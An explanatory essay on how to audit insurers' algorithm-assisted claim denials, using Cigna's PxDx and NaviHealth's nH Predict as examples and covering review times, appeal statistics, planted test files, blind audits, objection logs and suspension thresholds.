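Review times can show that nobody read the files. The best-known example is PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which the US insurer Cigna uses to check claims for care patients have already received. Alan Muney, then a Cigna executive, and his team built it around a list of tests and treatments that the company accepts for particular illnesses. If the procedure on a claim doesn't match the diagnosis, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. PxDx makes no predictions, so it is much simpler than nH Predict, but it also depends on a doctor's signature.

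The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal documents about Cigna's system. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Two minutes per claim would have taken about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. The number of denials alone is therefore strong evidence that she did not properly review each claim, however Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled.

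Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that no patient went without care, since the reviews took place after treatment. When reporters asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said that description was incorrect but repeatedly declined to explain. Muney, who defends the system, told ProPublica that PxDx cases are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

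Muney's defence is partly reasonable. An ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of these tests, so fully reviewing each one would be wasteful. That is a reason to let a published rule decide small claims, but it doesn't explain why a patient should receive a letter signed by a doctor who never opened his file. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got such a letter about a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed his deficiency. A different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

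Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, the company called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits. He let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because, Courthouse News reports, Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The UnitedHealth case survived for a similar reason.

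Judges generally assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff (2026) in Law360.

Most review times are harder to interpret than Cigna's. An average of five minutes could come from 90 reviews that took ten seconds and ten that took 48 minutes. A file may stay open while the reviewer is at lunch, and staff who know someone is timing them can leave it open on purpose. Some quick reviews are also sound, because approving four more days for a patient on a drip may take 20 seconds.

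An investigator should look at the spread of review times for denials alone, and at which documents the reviewer opened. If a denial was signed before anyone opened the therapist's latest note, that is strong evidence that the reviewer simply accepted the algorithm's recommendation. A minimum time per case would mostly lead reviewers to keep files open longer without reading them.

### What appeals can prove

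Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 120 (12%) of them and win 96 (80%) of those appeals. The share of all denials that were wrong is still unknown, because nobody has examined the 880 that patients did not appeal. These figures therefore don't justify a claim by the insurer that fewer than one denial in ten was wrong, or a claim by a critic that four in five were.

If every denial were appealed, between 9.6% and 97.6% would be overturned. The share is 96 ÷ 1,000 if none of those 880 would have been overturned, and (96 + 880) ÷ 1,000 if all of them would have been.

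Actual national figures are close to these. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the data that insurers must submit to CMS. In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the refusals and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned about 380,000 refusals at least partly, while some 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. If all had been appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. These figures cover every type of care because CMS does not collect them by service. CMS is piloting more detailed reporting this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

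The 96 refusals that were reversed were not necessarily all bad decisions. KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents, and those refusals would have been reasonable when the insurer made them. It is also risky to compare insurers by their reversal rates. Kaiser had the lowest rate, at 51%, but its members appealed only 1.6% of refusals, so more than 98% were not tested on appeal.

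The range is narrower if people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. Reviewers would then overturn at most 80% of the 880 unexamined denials, and the upper limit for all denials would drop from 97.6% to 80%. But some patients with strong cases may be unable to appeal, such as those with dementia and no family nearby.

Independent clinicians could instead decide a random sample of the 880. If they overturned 20% of the sample, the estimate for all denials would be 96 + 176 = 272, or about 27%.

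### The "90% error rate"

The same arithmetic applies to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. We can't tell from these figures how many of the other 9,980 would be reversed on appeal, so the share of all denials that an appeal would overturn could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

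If so few patients really appeal, appeals protect almost nobody, which is a serious criticism of the system. Such a low appeal rate would also make the 90% figure nearly useless for estimating how many denials were wrong.

The inspector general's figures on refused nursing-home admissions are more informative, because patients appealed far more often. When patients appealed NaviHealth's refusals, 97% were overturned. If they appealed at the overall rate of 18%, at least 17% of all its refusals were overturned. That minimum is troubling, but it covers admissions, not the shortened stays in the lawsuit.

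Calling 90% an "error rate" also blames the algorithm for decisions that people made. Suppose nH Predict makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them lead to denials, and 90 of those denials are wrong. Then 90% of the denials are wrong, but only 9% of the predictions lead to a wrong denial. Neither figure measures how far the predicted lengths of stay were from the actual ones.

Reversal rates also vary with the type of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers overturned only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals. The original refusals may have been sounder, or the insurers may have been less willing to reverse them.

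### Planting wrong recommendations

An insurer can test its reviewers by planting errors, much as researchers did in the trials with physicians. It can copy closed files, replace the names and attach recommendations that are clearly wrong, such as ending payment on day 13 for a patient who is due to receive intravenous medicine until day 29. It then puts the copies in the ordinary queue, where any reviewer who reads them should object to the recommendations.

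No real patient's care should depend on the result of the test. If the test uses copies of closed files, the software only has to block any letter or phone call that a copy might trigger. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the copies and remove them the same day. Altering a current patient's prediction would be more realistic, but one mistake could end that patient's care.

The test also needs files with correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Reviewers can tell the difference if they reject 30 of 40 wrong recommendations and four of 40 correct ones, but not if they reject four of each. Rejecting 30 of 40 wrong recommendations is compatible with a true detection rate from about 59% to 87%, so a test of this size is better for judging a department than for judging one physician.

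The errors planted to test reviewers should vary in difficulty. In the most obvious case, the summary describes a woman with a broken hip and the notes describe a man recovering from a stroke. Anyone who signs that file has not read it. A single line about a fall the previous night is much easier to miss, and a reviewer who misses it may only have been tired.

Staff should know that some files are planted, but not which ones. Individual scores should not affect anyone's rating. If they did, reviewers would spend their time looking for tests and warning each other about them.

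A good score doesn't prove that staff are free to disagree. A case manager may reject a planted date because it doesn't count towards her target, then accept a similar date for a real patient. The insurer can learn more by sending the same files through each stage of the review. If case managers object to 36 of the 40 wrong dates but physicians still end payment in 30 of those 36 cases, the insurer should examine the physicians' decisions.

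### Blind audits

In a blind audit of real decisions, the organisation draws a random sample of patients who reached their predicted discharge date, including those who did not appeal and those whose stays it extended. Outside clinicians decide from the records whether each patient still needed daily skilled care on that date. They must not see the prediction, the insurer's decision or what happened to the patient afterwards. Staff may have copied the target date into the notes, so somebody has to remove it before the review.

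Two clinicians should judge each file independently. If they disagree on 20% of the files, a reported error rate of 5% doesn't mean much.

Without the audit, the override rate doesn't show how many of the model's errors staff corrected. Suppose auditors examine 300 files and find that 45 patients still needed care on the predicted date. Staff had extended six of the 300 stays, an override rate of 2%. Even if all six were among the 45, staff corrected only 13% of the model's errors, and 39 people lost their coverage too soon.

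An audit of a sample can find no errors even when some decisions are wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean audit at least one time in 20. That rate is 4.9% for 60 files and 1.0% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives nearly the same answer. If an insurer ends 20,000 stays a year and an audit of 60 finds no errors, it could still be ending almost 1,000 wrongly. After a clean audit of 300, the figure could be about 200.

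A random sample can also miss a problem that affects a small group. If 2% of patients must keep weight off a broken leg, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. The model could be wrong about half of those patients and add only three errors to the total. Auditors should draw extra files from groups that the model may be wrong about, and count each group according to its true share of patients when estimating the overall error rate.

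Auditors working from records will miss anything nobody wrote down, such as the fact that Mrs Hale can't use the toilet alone. For a small part of the sample, an auditor could visit the patient before her coverage ends. Planted files are better than audits for finding a doctor who signs without reading, because an audit checks whether the result was right, and he will pass as long as the model is correct.

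### Outcomes after discharge

An insurer should also follow patients after payment ends. It can count how many return to hospital, visit an emergency department, go back to a nursing home or die within 30 days. It should also check whether patients left the nursing home at all. Dolores Millam stayed in hers at her own expense, so a count of readmissions would not have shown a problem.

Simple comparisons of patient outcomes are likely to mislead. Suppose 10% of patients who leave on the predicted date return to hospital within a month, compared with 20% of those whose stays the staff extended. Staff presumably extended the stays of sicker patients, so the difference doesn't show that longer stays are harmful. Adjusting for age and diagnosis helps only with recorded differences, and staff may have acted on something that wasn't recorded.

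An insurer that assigns files to physicians in rotation can make a fairer comparison, similar to the one Angelova, Dobbie and Yang made between bail judges. Rotation should give lenient and strict physicians similar patients on average. Suppose lenient physicians end payment on the predicted date for 40% of their patients and strict physicians for 60%, and that 11% of the lenient physicians' patients return to hospital, compared with 13% of the strict physicians' patients. For every 100 patients, the strict physicians then end payment on that date for 20 more and have two more readmissions, or one extra readmission for every ten additional stays they cut off.

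The calculation assumes that strict and lenient physicians differ in no other way that affects readmission. The insurer would also need about 4,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between readmission rates of 11% and 13%. One physician is likely to decide far fewer cases than that in a year.

### Logging and investigating objections

Staff often notice a problem before it appears in the statistics. But the NaviHealth complaints of 2021 may never have gone further than a supervisor, so objections need to reach someone who does not report to the managers responsible for savings.

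Some people at Cigna also had doubts about PxDx. A former executive who helped conceive it told ProPublica that colleagues thought such fast denials might fall into a "legal gray zone". They sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it. Two former Cigna doctors thought the system was unfair to patients. Somebody has to check what a practice does to patients as well as whether it is legal.

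An entry in an objections log should take only a few minutes to write. It needs to record:

- the patient and the recommendation
- what the employee thinks should happen, and the fact that supports it
- who made the decision and what reason they gave
- whether the patient is still receiving care

If an employee objects to ending payment for a patient who is still being treated, a clinician who had no part in the decision should answer the same day, and payment should continue until then. The investigator should then look for similar cases. If the objection concerns a patient on intravenous antibiotics, the investigator can check everyone who received that treatment in the past six months. If payment ended early for 14 of 20 such patients, the cause is probably a rule or a habit. If it ended early for only one, a single misjudgement is more likely. The employee should get a written answer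 in either case.

An empty log of objections may mean that staff are content or that they are afraid to object. If auditors find 39 stays that ended too soon and nobody objected to any of them, staff either missed the errors or kept quiet, and private interviews may show which. Objections will probably rise when a log first opens, and managers should not have a target for reducing them.

When an employee objects to a recommendation, hiding her name from her supervisor gives her some protection, but the details of the case will often identify her. For the next year, someone outside her department should have to approve any dismissal, poor rating or increase in her caseload. The employer could still dismiss her for an unrelated reason, such as late paperwork, but it would have to convince someone with nothing to gain from her leaving. The protection should also cover employees who object honestly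 and turn out to be wrong, since otherwise only those who are certain will speak up.

Once a year, the organisation should compare what happened to staff who objected with what happened to similar colleagues. If 5% of those colleagues lost their jobs that year but 15% of the objectors did, the difference would need explaining.

### When to suspend the model

Before it sees any results, an organisation should decide what would make it suspend the model, because a manager under pressure to save money can explain away almost any number afterwards. Some events should trigger an immediate suspension, including wrong data reaching the model, as happened in Allegheny County, and evidence that a supervisor punished someone for departing from a prediction.

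Other triggers need a numerical threshold. For example, an insurer might audit 60 terminations a month and suspend the model if five or more were wrong. The table shows how often the model would be suspended at different true error rates.

| True share of wrong terminations | Chance of suspension in any month |
|---|---|
| 2% | under 1% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 73% |

This threshold would rarely suspend a good system by chance, but it could miss a mediocre one for months. The insurer could also open an investigation whenever it finds three errors. That would happen in 58% of months if the true error rate were 5%, and in 12% if it were 2%. Deciding how many wrong terminations to tolerate is an ethical judgement as well as a statistical one. At a 2% error rate, an insurer that ends 20,000 stays a year would wrongly end the stays of 400 people.

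During a suspension, clinicians keep reviewing stays without seeing the predictions. The insurer also has to drop any target based on the predictions, or staff will keep working towards the averages they remember. It should reopen the decisions it has made since the fault began and contact the patients, because most of them will never appeal. Someone with no responsibility for savings should decide when to restart the model, and only after tests show that the fault is gone.

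### A checklist for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer, not the organisation, should choose which files to read and which staff to interview. If time is short, the most useful step is probably to find out what happened to the patient and the employee in each of the last ten cases where someone disagreed with the model.

| Ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Every approved use, target and permission rule | Staff describe one that is not on the list |
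| Overrides by office, reviewer and direction | They fell after a new target, or later reviewers reversed most of them |
| Answers that staff changed after seeing the result | Most changes push the result the same way |
| Denials per physician, with times and documents opened | Physicians signed without opening the latest clinical notes |
| Appeals won and lost, and denials nobody appealed | Managers treat unappealed denials as correct |
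| Results for planted files, both wrong and correct | Reviewers reject both at about the same rate |
| Blind audits, with sample sizes and auditors' disagreements | Managers treat a clean sample of 60 as proof |
| Outcomes after payment ended | The comparison ignores how ill patients were |
| The objections log, with every answer | It is empty, or the person who made the decision also answered the objection |
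| Ratings and dismissals of staff who disagreed | They fared worse than similar colleagues |
| Suspension thresholds, and the date of each | Managers chose them after seeing the results, or nobody has the power to act on them |
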